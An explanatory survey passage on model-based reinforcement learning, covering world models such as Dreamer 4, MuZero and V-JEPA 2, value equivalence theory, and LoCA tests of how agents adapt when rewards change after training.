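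*V-JEPA 2* uses the same approach on physical robots. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, which contains no robot actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a smaller network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. The resulting planner moved objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. For longer tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, people did part of the planning by supplying images of intermediate goals.

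*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) learns behaviour the way Dreamer does, but its world model has only an encoder, dynamics and a decoder, with no reward predictor. A separate network translates a text or video prompt into a sequence of latent states for the agent to pass through, and the reward is the similarity between these states and the ones the agent imagines. A new actor and critic then learn the task in imagination.

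When the prompt asks the agent to run, the target sequence begins with a body that is already upright, but the agent may be lying on the ground. GenRL therefore shifts the target along the imagined sequence to find the best match, so that the agent has time to get up first.

On 14 tasks with text prompts, GenRL averaged 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is an expert. The best model-free method, which had to train a whole agent for each task, averaged 0.41. But the training data included examples of all 14 behaviours. GenRL also scored 1.01 on a walking task but only 0.35 on making a humanoid stick figure run.

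### Adding tasks to a finished model

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, apply a similar order of training to a much larger agent, Dreamer 4. It learns to play Minecraft from recordings alone, in three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video and the effects of actions from 2,541 hours of human play.
2. The researchers add an input for the task and small output networks that predict actions and rewards. They continue to train the whole model, including its video prediction.
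3. They freeze the main network and train only the policy and value outputs on imagined play.

The part of the network that receives the task can read everything else, but nothing else can read it. The task can therefore affect the predicted future only by changing the agent's actions. Without this restriction, the model might predict that a diamond will appear because the task is to find one.

The restriction controls what information the model uses when it runs, but the rewards can still affect its weights during the second phase. Half of the training sequences in this phase show players completing one of the tasks, and a model that learned its dynamics from these would predict success too often. The researchers therefore trained video prediction only on the other half, which they drew from all the recordings.

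Dreamer 4 learned 20 tasks, such as gathering materials and making tools. To collect diamonds, it received a series of these tasks as prompts, so its objective changed within each episode. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. A policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. But each of Dreamer 4's tasks is identified by a number, so adding a 21st would require new reward labels and more training.

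A test with a human player gives better evidence about the model itself. The player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside each model's simulation of the game. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in an earlier model called Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures the player had not built. It had probably learned what players tend to build next, rather than what placing one block does. A model trained on recordings of people pursuing goals can mix those goals into its dynamics in this way, even if training never uses a reward.

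Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, keep the world model and the source of reward fixed and change only the policy. Their method, RAW-Dream, improves a robot policy inside a video model trained on other tasks. A general vision-language model takes each generated video and the instruction as input and classifies whether the robot succeeded. The policy first imitates one demonstration of each new task, so the method still needs a little task data. Training in the video model then improved success by 8.9% on four sets of simulated tasks. On physical robots, with three demonstrations per task, it raised success by 21.7 percentage points.

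When the world model and the judge are both learned, the policy can find actions that only appear to work. For example, the model may produce a video in which an object ends up in the right place, although the real action would have missed. RAW-Dream replays each apparently successful sequence of actions with different random noise in the video model. If the judge classifies the replay as a failure, the algorithm discards the attempt.

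### Rewards calculated from named properties

Most of these agents need training or a general-purpose encoder to connect a new objective to the latent state. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, make the connection explicit. They modify DreamerV3 so that a small network first estimates a few named properties of the state, such as the agent's coordinates. A reward function written by the user then calculates the reward from these properties alone:

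$$p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t) = \sum_{s_t} p(r_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_t \mid z_t,h_t)$$

Here $s_t$ stands for the named properties. Suppose the goal is column 2, row 5, and the network gives a 90% chance that the agent is in column 2 and an 80% chance that it is in row 5. The model treats the two as independent, so the predicted chance of a reward is 72%. The user can move the goal by changing the coordinates in the formula, with no relabelling and no new reward predictor.

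The rest of the latent state is unrestricted. In the grid environments, for example, the reward depends only on position, but the agent also has to track which way it is facing. The model can store that direction in its latent state without a named variable for it.

Tamassia and colleagues used five environments. Two were four-room grids, one small and one large, and two were three-dimensional versions seen from the agent's viewpoint, with finer movements in the larger one. The fifth was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the four-room environments, the agent trained with a goal in the top-right room and then received a new goal in the bottom-left room. In Sokoban, the boxes had to go to targets on the opposite side.

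During training, the researchers gave one version the correct properties of every state it visited (full supervision) and another the correct properties of only the possible goal states (partial supervision). A third version received only the training reward.

In the first test, the two supervised versions had to reach the new goals by planning, without further training. A tree search expanded 256 possible continuations before each step. The table shows percentage success rates with full supervision. Harder tasks start further from the goal or require moving more boxes.

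| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Large grid | 100 | 100 | 22 |
| Small 3D rooms | 78 | 100 | 67 |
| Large 3D rooms | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Overall success was 75.6% with full supervision and 69.6% with partial supervision. The same search succeeded 79.3% of the time with a perfect simulator, so most of the failures probably came from the search rather than the learned model. A search gets no guidance when none of its imagined paths reach the goal, as with the corridor planner that looked only two steps ahead. A critic could provide guidance, but the critic from training had learned values for the old goal.

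In the second test, the agents could train in imagination before acting. The fully supervised agent kept its dynamics model fixed, trained a new actor and critic, and adapted almost immediately in all five environments. The partially supervised agent had trouble only in the large 3D rooms.

The researchers trained a new reward predictor, continue predictor, actor and critic for DreamerV3 on relabelled data. In the strict test, which kept the dynamics fixed and replaced only these parts, DreamerV3 failed to adapt in every environment. When the whole world model could change too, it adapted only in the small grid.

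Part of this failure has little to do with the change of objective. DreamerV3 had not learned the original task in the large grid or in Sokoban, so it had no competence there to carry over. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. The version without supervision of the properties failed on the same two training tasks and also needed relabelled data, yet it adapted in four of the five environments, including at least one where it had not learned the original task. The structure of its reward predictor may have made the new reward easier to learn.

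The results also seem to conflict with those of Plan2Explore, which used relabelling successfully. But Plan2Explore spent its whole training looking for new situations, and many of its test tasks gave informative rewards at every step. Tamassia and colleagues trained each agent mainly on one goal and gave a reward only for reaching it. Their experiment therefore shows that relabelling can fail after narrow training, but not that it fails in general.

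The new method requires someone to choose in advance the right properties for describing goals. In the grids, a user can reward the agent for reaching any position but not for facing north, even though the latent state contains its direction. Reliable transfer also requires correct labels during training, at least for the states that might become goals. If the network learns from only a few labelled positions, it may assign one of them to every state it doesn't recognise. The agent would then collect imagined rewards in the wrong place. Tamassia and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising overconfident predictions.

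## World models trained to predict value

DreamerV3's latent state holds much of what the agent sees, because a decoder has to reconstruct each image from it. MuZero, a DeepMind agent, has no decoder, and its world model learns to predict only rewards, values and the agent's own choice of actions. These predictions were enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Because it learns to predict only these quantities, MuZero's model is also tied much more closely to the objective than DreamerV3's is.

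### Three functions and a tree search

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built MuZero from three neural networks.

| Function | Notation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$ | Latent state for the present, from past observations |
| Dynamics | $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$ | Reward and next latent state after an imagined action |
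| Prediction | $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$ | Probability of each action, and a value |

The number of imagined steps is $k$. In the five-cell corridor with the goal at cell 5, $h$ turns a picture of cell 3 into a latent state. Given that state and the action "right", $g$ should return a reward of 0 and a new latent state. Given the new state, $f$ should return a value of 1 and a high probability for "right".

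At every decision, MuZero runs a tree search in this model, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation has three steps:

1. The search starts from the present latent state and moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest score in each state.
2. When it reaches an action it has not tried before, $g$ produces a new latent state, and $f$ gives that state's value and action probabilities.
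3. The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, and uses the total to update the average return of every action on the path.

The score of an action in step 1 is

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the average return found so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried an action, and $P$ is the probability from $f$, known as the *policy prior*. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. When the search ends, MuZero picks an action with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

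The prior strongly influences which moves the search tries. Suppose one move has an average return of 0.6 and an untried move has a prior of 1%. After 800 simulations, the untried move's score is only about 0.36, so the search will normally not have tried it, however good it is. MuZero adds random noise to the prior in training games so that such moves are occasionally tried.

AlphaZero runs a similar search but uses the real rules to find the next position, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero uses the real environment only to check which moves are legal in the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game.

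### A loss with no observations in it

MuZero trains all three functions together. It takes a stretch of recorded experience, feeds the actions that really happened through $g$ for $K = 5$ steps, and compares the outputs with three targets:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The reward target $u$ is the reward the agent received. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the discounted sum of the next few rewards and the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of search simulations that went to each action. The last term keeps the network weights small.

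This loss has no term for predicting the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the latent state need not correspond to the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the image. All three targets also depend on the objective, since $\pi$ comes from a search for high returns. If every reward were zero, DreamerV3 would still learn to predict images, while a latent state that never changed could minimize MuZero's loss.

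For a fixed objective, this works very well. MuZero beat the previous best agent, which was model-free, on 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory of such models. By a model they mean a reward function $r$ together with transition probabilities $p$. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the model defines a *Bellman update*:

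$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

To compare two models, one first chooses some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions, $\mathcal{V}$. The models are *value equivalent* for that choice if they agree on the update for every pairing of a policy with a function:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and } v\in\mathcal{V}$$

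A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about transitions. Let $\Pi$ contain only "always right", and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only the optimal values for a goal at cell 5. In the real corridor, a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, which has value 0.9. Suppose a model instead has that step lead to cell 4 (value 1) with probability 9/19 and otherwise leave the agent in cell 2 (value 0.81). The average is still 0.9, so the model is value equivalent to the real corridor. But if the goal moves to cell 3, the model wrongly predicts that a step right from cell 2 never reaches it.

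Adding functions to $\mathcal{V}$ rules out such models. If the values for a goal at cell 1 are added, the false model no longer qualifies, because it gives an average of 0.91 instead of 0.9. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink as $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ grow. Adding a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ rules out nothing new. If the rewards are known, only the true transition table remains once $\mathcal{V}$ contains five linearly independent functions and $\Pi$ contains two policies that between them cover both actions in every cell. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves related conditions on goals and rewards under which an agent's action values determine the transitions.

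A small network can't model every transition accurately, and training it to try uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect value. In experiments on two grid-like tasks and a pole-balancing task, Grimm and colleagues restricted the size of the models and found that those trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained to predict transitions. Training for value equivalence is a good choice if the objective will stay the same.

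In a second paper, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, dropped the separate set of functions. A model is *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function:

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi$$

Many different models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. If $\Pi$ contains at least all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in a model meeting the condition is also optimal in the real environment. One such model of a four-room grid included many diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow, but the errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the right value. The errors cancel only for the reward function that defined those values, and the guarantee does not cover other rewards.

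Even for its own reward, MuZero's guarantee is limited to one policy. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, making MuZero's loss small also makes its model properly value equivalent for the policy the agent currently follows. They then trained the model on stored past policies and their values as well, which improved the median Atari score slightly but significantly.

### Two states that differ only in where a box stands

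Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a door, and a box that never gets in its way stands either by the window or by the wall. Let $A$ and $B$ be two states that differ only in the box's position. Both have the same rewards and the same value under any policy that ignores the box, and the same actions are best in both. A value-equivalent model may therefore merge them, so that $h(A) = h(B)$. *Proper Value Equivalence* shows formally that if part of the state never affects value, a model can give that part any dynamics.

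Later, the user wants the box by the window, so the new reward is 1 in $A$ and 0 in $B$. Any reward predictor $\rho$ that reads the latent state must satisfy

$$\rho(h(A)) = \rho(h(B))$$

If both states are equally common in the data, the best prediction is 0.5 for each. Relabelling stored experience does not help, because the labels are already correct and the input lacks the information needed to tell the states apart. The designers have to retrain the representation function and then the dynamics function, which was never trained to predict what happens to a box when the robot pushes it. In Dreamer, by contrast, both functions can usually be kept when the reward changes, because the representation must include the box's position to reconstruct the image.

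The loss permits merging but does not force it, so a large network may still keep traces of the box. How much it keeps has to be tested. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a separate decoder on MuZero's latent states without letting the decoder's training change those states. In a maze game called Chaser, the decoder could locate the player's character precisely at the current step, but not five imagined steps ahead. The model's predicted states had lost that precise position, even though it matters for the current objective.

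In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) measured how a value target affects what the latent state encodes in a controlled setting. The agent, modelled on DreamerV3, received images that encoded four slowly changing quantities along with a much more conspicuous distraction. When the value target depended on one weighted sum of the four quantities, a simple probe of the latent state explained only 10% of their variation. When the target included all four, the probe explained 77%. The latent state encoded as many quantities as the target had independent combinations, from one to four, and giving a single target more weight did not add a second quantity. This suggests that training on several different rewards would preserve more of the information a later reward might depend on.

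These numbers come from an artificial environment with linear targets, where the distraction dominated the agent's reconstruction loss. In another of Vakalis's environments, each observation showed the four quantities directly, so reconstruction alone captured all of them and the choice of value target made no difference. The result therefore applies to information that no other part of the training supplies. MuZero has no reconstruction loss, so it probably depends on its targets for more of what it represents.

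### Accuracy close to the agent's own policy

A model can also depend on the objective through the actions it predicts well. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 in Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 in the Atari game Breakout. In each environment, actions had predictable results. The researchers compared the discounted reward that a sequence of $h$ actions really earns with the reward that the model predicts for it:

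$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

They did this for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the error grew as the sequence became less likely under the agent's own policy. Even for that policy, the error grew with the number of steps, so the models were not fully value equivalent for the behaviour that produced their training data.

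The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search will not find a better policy if the model fails to predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test extended only five steps ahead.

He and colleagues then tested how much the model contributed to planning. They replaced the learned value at the end of each simulated path with the result of random actions in the model, and ran the search with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, the search treated all actions as equally promising at first.

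| Environment | Search without the prior | Search with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent | Beats the prior acting alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior acting alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Does not beat the prior acting alone |

They also ran the same searches with a perfect model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt the search much more with the learned model than with the perfect one, which suggests that errors in the learned model were to blame. This was not the case in Breakout, so the failure there may have more to do with how hard the game is to search.

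He and colleagues propose that the prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. The prior learns to match the agent's behaviour, which produces the training data, and the model is most accurate on actions that are common in those data. Measurements in Cart Pole support this explanation. Early in training, the paths that the search simulated had smaller value errors with the prior than without it.

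MuZero's competence therefore depends partly on its prior, which encodes the old objective. If an engineer gave MuZero a new reward and kept the prior, it would steer the search towards actions that served the old reward. Removing the prior would send the search into regions where the model is unreliable, and in Lunar Lander that was enough to ruin performance on the original task. The chess program told to lose had similar trouble with its move suggestions, but it had the exact rules, so a large enough search would have found the right moves. MuZero has only a learned model, so a larger search may just find more of the model's mistakes.

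This is an inference, because He and colleagues never changed the reward. They also warn that their conclusions don't apply directly to other model-based agents, particularly those that add further losses to MuZero's. Complex games don't necessarily make the model worse. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training, and it kept pace with a search that used the real rules. In Atari, the benefit of searching longer levelled off at around 100 simulations. The searches in both games used the prior and the learned values, so they don't show how the model would do without them.

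### Adding other predictions to the loss

Training on value alone causes problems even when the objective stays fixed. *λ-models* (2023) notes that such losses can be too weak for stable learning, especially with continuous states and actions, and discusses an extra loss to stabilise it. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's loss and related losses, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections.

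A common remedy is *self-supervised* prediction, in which the agent's own observations provide the targets. Anand and colleagues added three such losses to MuZero, one at a time:

- *Reconstruction* trains a decoder to produce the future image from the predicted latent state.
- A *contrastive* loss trains the model to tell the real future from unrelated moments.
- A *self-predictive* loss trains the model to match the latent state that the agent's own encoder later computes from the real image.

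The tests used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game and then played levels it had never seen. The maximum score is 1.

| Agent | Average score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
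| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The second agent learned a model but did not plan with it, so much of the model's benefit came from better internal representations. The extra losses barely helped when the agents trained on ten levels, but helped a lot with 100 or more. With reconstruction, the model could also follow the character in Chaser several steps ahead. Training MuZero to predict only reward and value was therefore not enough, even for its original objective.

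New levels keep the same objective, however. On robot tasks with unfamiliar reward functions, the added losses brought no clear benefit.

The loss that did best on Procgen also gives the weakest protection against merging. If the encoder leaves out the box, the latent state it computes from the next image lacks the box too, and the model can predict that state perfectly. Reconstruction penalises merging $A$ and $B$ because the two images differ. A contrastive loss may also do so, if the position of the box helps identify the right future. A designer who expects the objective to change therefore has a reason to prefer reconstruction, despite its lower score.

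Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) later examined what reconstruction adds. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, they trained MuZero with a decoder on 9×9 Go, the board game Gomoku and three Atari games. They also trained the Atari agents to keep imagined latent states consistent with real ones. Playing strength changed little. The decoded images were mostly accurate for familiar positions, but less accurate for positions from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered. In the Atari games, they became much worse after more than five imagined steps, the number used in training. Adding a decoder therefore did not make the model accurate far from the agent's usual behaviour.

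MuZero plays well despite these errors, and Guei and colleagues attribute this to its search. The search scores each action by averaging the values of many imagined states, and in Go and Gomoku the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. Larger searches improved play in both games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man performance fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations, possibly because errors in the predicted values built up.

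Averaging cancels errors only if some estimates are too high and others too low. After the objective changes, a value network that still reflects the old one would consistently overrate the same kinds of state, and averaging more of its estimates would not correct that.

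## Experiments that change the reward after training

He and colleagues' results suggest that MuZero would struggle with a new reward, but they didn't test it with one. Psychologists devised tests of this kind for rats about a century ago. *Tell me why* describes an experiment by Tolman and Honzik in which one group of hungry rats found food at the end of a maze from the first day, and another group found none until the eleventh. Once the food appeared, the second group caught up with the first and even ran faster. These rats had learned the maze before it contained food, which psychologists call *latent learning*. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI systems lack this ability. The systems learn what their current task requires but struggle to use other information from training later, for example to reach a different goal in a familiar maze. Systems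 that could look up the relevant past episodes did better on many of the paper's tests.

*Reward devaluation* lowers the value of a reward after training. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, often by pairing it with an injection that causes illness (*Place vs. Response Learning*). A rat that keeps pressing is acting out of habit, while one that stops is using its knowledge of what the lever produces. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, report that both rats and people respond to devaluation after a little training but can stop responding to it after extensive training. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave 17 people a task with two choices in a row, where each first choice usually led to its own second stage but sometimes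 led to the other. When an unusual transition ends in a reward, a model-free learner, who repeats whatever was rewarded, will make the same first choice again. A model-based learner, who knows how the choices lead to the stages, will switch, because the other choice leads to that stage more often. People did some of both, with best-fitting weights of 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones.

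### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test for reinforcement learning agents. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, which are far apart, and only moves that reach one of them earn a reward.

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2.
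2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. Every episode now starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave, so it experiences the lower reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent again starts from all over the environment, with the new reward.

The agent receives no signal that anything has changed. To pass the test, it has to combine the new reward at T1 with what it learned earlier about T2, and act differently in places it has not visited since the change.

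In the five-cell corridor, let T1 be cell 1, T2 be cell 5 and the zone be cell 2, so that a step right from cell 2 leaves the agent where it is. Before the change, walking left from cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and walking right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. After the change, walking left is worth 0.9. The best direction reverses in cells 3 and 4, although the only new reward the agent has seen is for stepping from cell 2 to cell 1.

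LoCA demands more than some earlier tests on people and animals. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a human version in which people learn two fixed sequences of stimuli, see only the later parts with the rewards swapped, and then choose between the starting points. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that a successor representation can explain success when only the rewards change, because the old predictions of where each sequence leads are still correct. In LoCA, however, the old policy leads to T1 from most states, so predictions about that policy alone don't reveal the new best route.

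Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much further training the agent needed in the third phase. At regular intervals they stopped training, started the agent roughly halfway between the end states, and recorded the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reached T2 within a time limit. With $\Delta$ training steps between tests, the *LoCA regret* is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

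An agent that has worked out the new policy by the end of the second phase scores 0.

In a small grid, an agent that stored transitions and rewards in tables scored exactly 0 when it recalculated all its values at every step. It still scored 0 when the researchers made its model learn ten times more slowly or added irrelevant features to the state. Q-learning scored 39,520. The test therefore separates whether an agent uses a model from how fast it learns, which comparisons on a single task mix together.

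### MuZero in Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom with the car almost at rest. They compared MuZero with Sarsa, a model-free relative of Q-learning. The table shows the regret of agents that began with the new reward and of agents that had already gone through the first two phases.

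| Agent | No earlier training | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| MuZero, best setting | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| Ideal model-based agent | – | 0 |

Earlier training reduced MuZero's regret under the new reward by 85%, so a lot of what it had learned was still useful. But it still needed more experience from the rest of the environment, even though the problem was far simpler than the Atari games it plays well. Doubling the number of search simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference. Adding more random exploration to the search helped up to a point, but too much stopped MuZero from learning the right policy. The experiments used a public reimplementation of MuZero, so some of the shortfall could come from that code.

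### Three planners that learn equally fast

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test by measuring returns during the second phase, from starting points throughout the environment. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return both before and after the change. They dropped the regret measure because almost any agent, with or without a model, improves once it can explore the whole environment again.

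The first experiment compared three planners in a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three stored their models in tables and updated one state's value at every step.

| Model predicts | State whose value changes | Adapts |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| One step ahead | The agent's current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random state | No |

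All three learned the original task about equally fast, so an ordinary comparison would not have distinguished them.

The second planner fails because it updates values only where the agent is. After the first phase in the corridor, cells 3 and 4 have values of 3.6 and 3.24, both based on walking left to the reward of 4. The second phase lowers the value of cell 2 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In cell 3, a step left now looks worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a step right looks worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so the agent goes right. In cell 4, a step right earns 2, but a step left looks worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, so the agent turns around. Both planners that failed in the grid spent most of their time going back and forth like this and usually earned nothing. Sarsa did better because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

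The third planner's model depends on the old policy. It predicts where the agent will be after two steps, given only the first action, and it assumes the second action follows the behavior in the training data. In the corridor, an agent that stepped right from cell 3 almost always stepped left next. The model therefore predicts a return to cell 3, and planning with it never reveals that two steps right lead to cell 5.

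Van Seijen and colleagues had measured the cost of such models in their own grid.

| Model predicts | Regret with no earlier training | Regret after the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting further ahead helped the agent learn a single task faster but made it much worse at adapting. With the five-step model, earlier training did not help.

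Wan and colleagues believe that MuZero fails partly for the same reason as the planner that updates only its current state. The training targets for MuZero's value network include estimates that its search stored when the agent last visited a state. During the second phase, the stored estimates for the rest of the environment still reflect a reward of 4 at T1. MuZero could in principle correct for this by searching as far as T2, but reaching an end state in Mountain Car takes around 80 to 120 steps, so a search with 50 simulations has to rely on the value network.

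### Old rewards and forgotten ones

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-joint arm, with camera images as input and two targets in opposite corners. Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted when the reward changed. PlaNet plans from predicted rewards without a value function, so outdated values cannot explain its failure. The researchers traced the problem to the reward predictors.

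Both agents keep their past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. After the change, the buffer still contained many visits to T1 with a reward of 4, and the reward predictor kept overestimating the reward at T1. DreamerV2 did not recover even when it could move around the whole environment again and trained for much longer.

In a second version, the researchers emptied the buffer when the reward changed. The agents then learned the correct reward for T1, but their networks forgot the reward for T2 because they had no data from elsewhere. Keeping old data interferes with learning the new reward, but discarding it makes the network forget rewards that have not changed. A table avoids this forgetting, since updating one entry doesn't alter the others.

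### Three repairs

Wan and colleagues first built an agent without neural networks. It was based on Dyna, an older method that updates values using transitions generated by a learned model. Their version, *adaptive linear Dyna*, describes each state by a long list of on-off features. Distant states share few of these features, so learning about T1 barely affects predictions elsewhere. The agent plans from a buffer of states it has visited, including those from the first phase, so new values spread through the whole environment. In Mountain Car it came close to the best possible return after the change, even when half of its actions were replaced by random ones. The original linear Dyna, which planned from artificial feature lists, did not adapt. When the researchers used neural networks for the model and values, the dilemma returned, and none of the buffer sizes they tried solved it.

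*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which data the agent discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest sample when it is full. With *local forgetting*, a new sample replaces the oldest one from the same neighbourhood, so data from new visits to T1 replaces data from old visits to T1, and the data about T2 stays in the buffer. The agent measures closeness with a separate network, which is trained on random exploration to give similar representations to states one action apart.

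This was enough for a neural version of Dyna to adapt in Mountain Car and in a small grid world with image input. In Mountain Car it stored about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary buffer failed even with 4.5 million. In the grid world, the largest ordinary buffers reached nearly the best return while new data about T1 outnumbered the old and some data about T2 remained, but their performance fell as the T2 data disappeared.

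PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so the researchers kept the old sequences and erased only the outdated rewards, which let the dynamics model keep learning from the old movements. Both agents then came close to the best return on the arm task, and DreamerV2 also succeeded when the targets moved between episodes. With local forgetting, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, whereas with a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5. With a small ordinary buffer it also predicted about 1, but it had forgotten T2.

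Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) instead divided the reward predictor in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent groups states by reward, and in these tests it always found three groups: T1, T2 and all other states. Each group has its own reward predictor and list of stored samples. When the agent receives an unexpected reward in one group, it clears that group's list and retrains only that group's predictor. The encoder, the dynamics and the other reward predictors stay frozen, while the value function learns from the updated model.

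PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster with these *partial models* than with local forgetting, and needed about as much memory and time as the ordinary agents. Results were similar when the rewards were noisy and when the zone around T1 became slippery after the change. This is close to a swap of the objective in the strict sense, since the agent keeps its dynamics model and replaces part of its reward predictor. But the method relies on good initial exploration and on rewards that fall into clear groups. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also note that the arm task is short, with about 25 actions needed on average to reach a target, and that longer tasks may need better planning as well.

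### DreamerV3 and newer agents

There appear to be no published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or any newer agent. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 but took the settings for their Dreamer agent from the earlier DreamerV2 experiments. Most recent work on adapting DreamerV3 changes the dynamics and keeps the reward the same. For example, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adapts robots to changes in their own dynamics and suggests reward changes as future work.

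These studies suggest that the dilemma over whether to keep old data persists in DreamerV3. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes a version that detects a change in dynamics and discards old experience while keeping its encoder. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training only on recent experience helped after a permanent change but reduced the score from 936 to 735 when nothing had changed.

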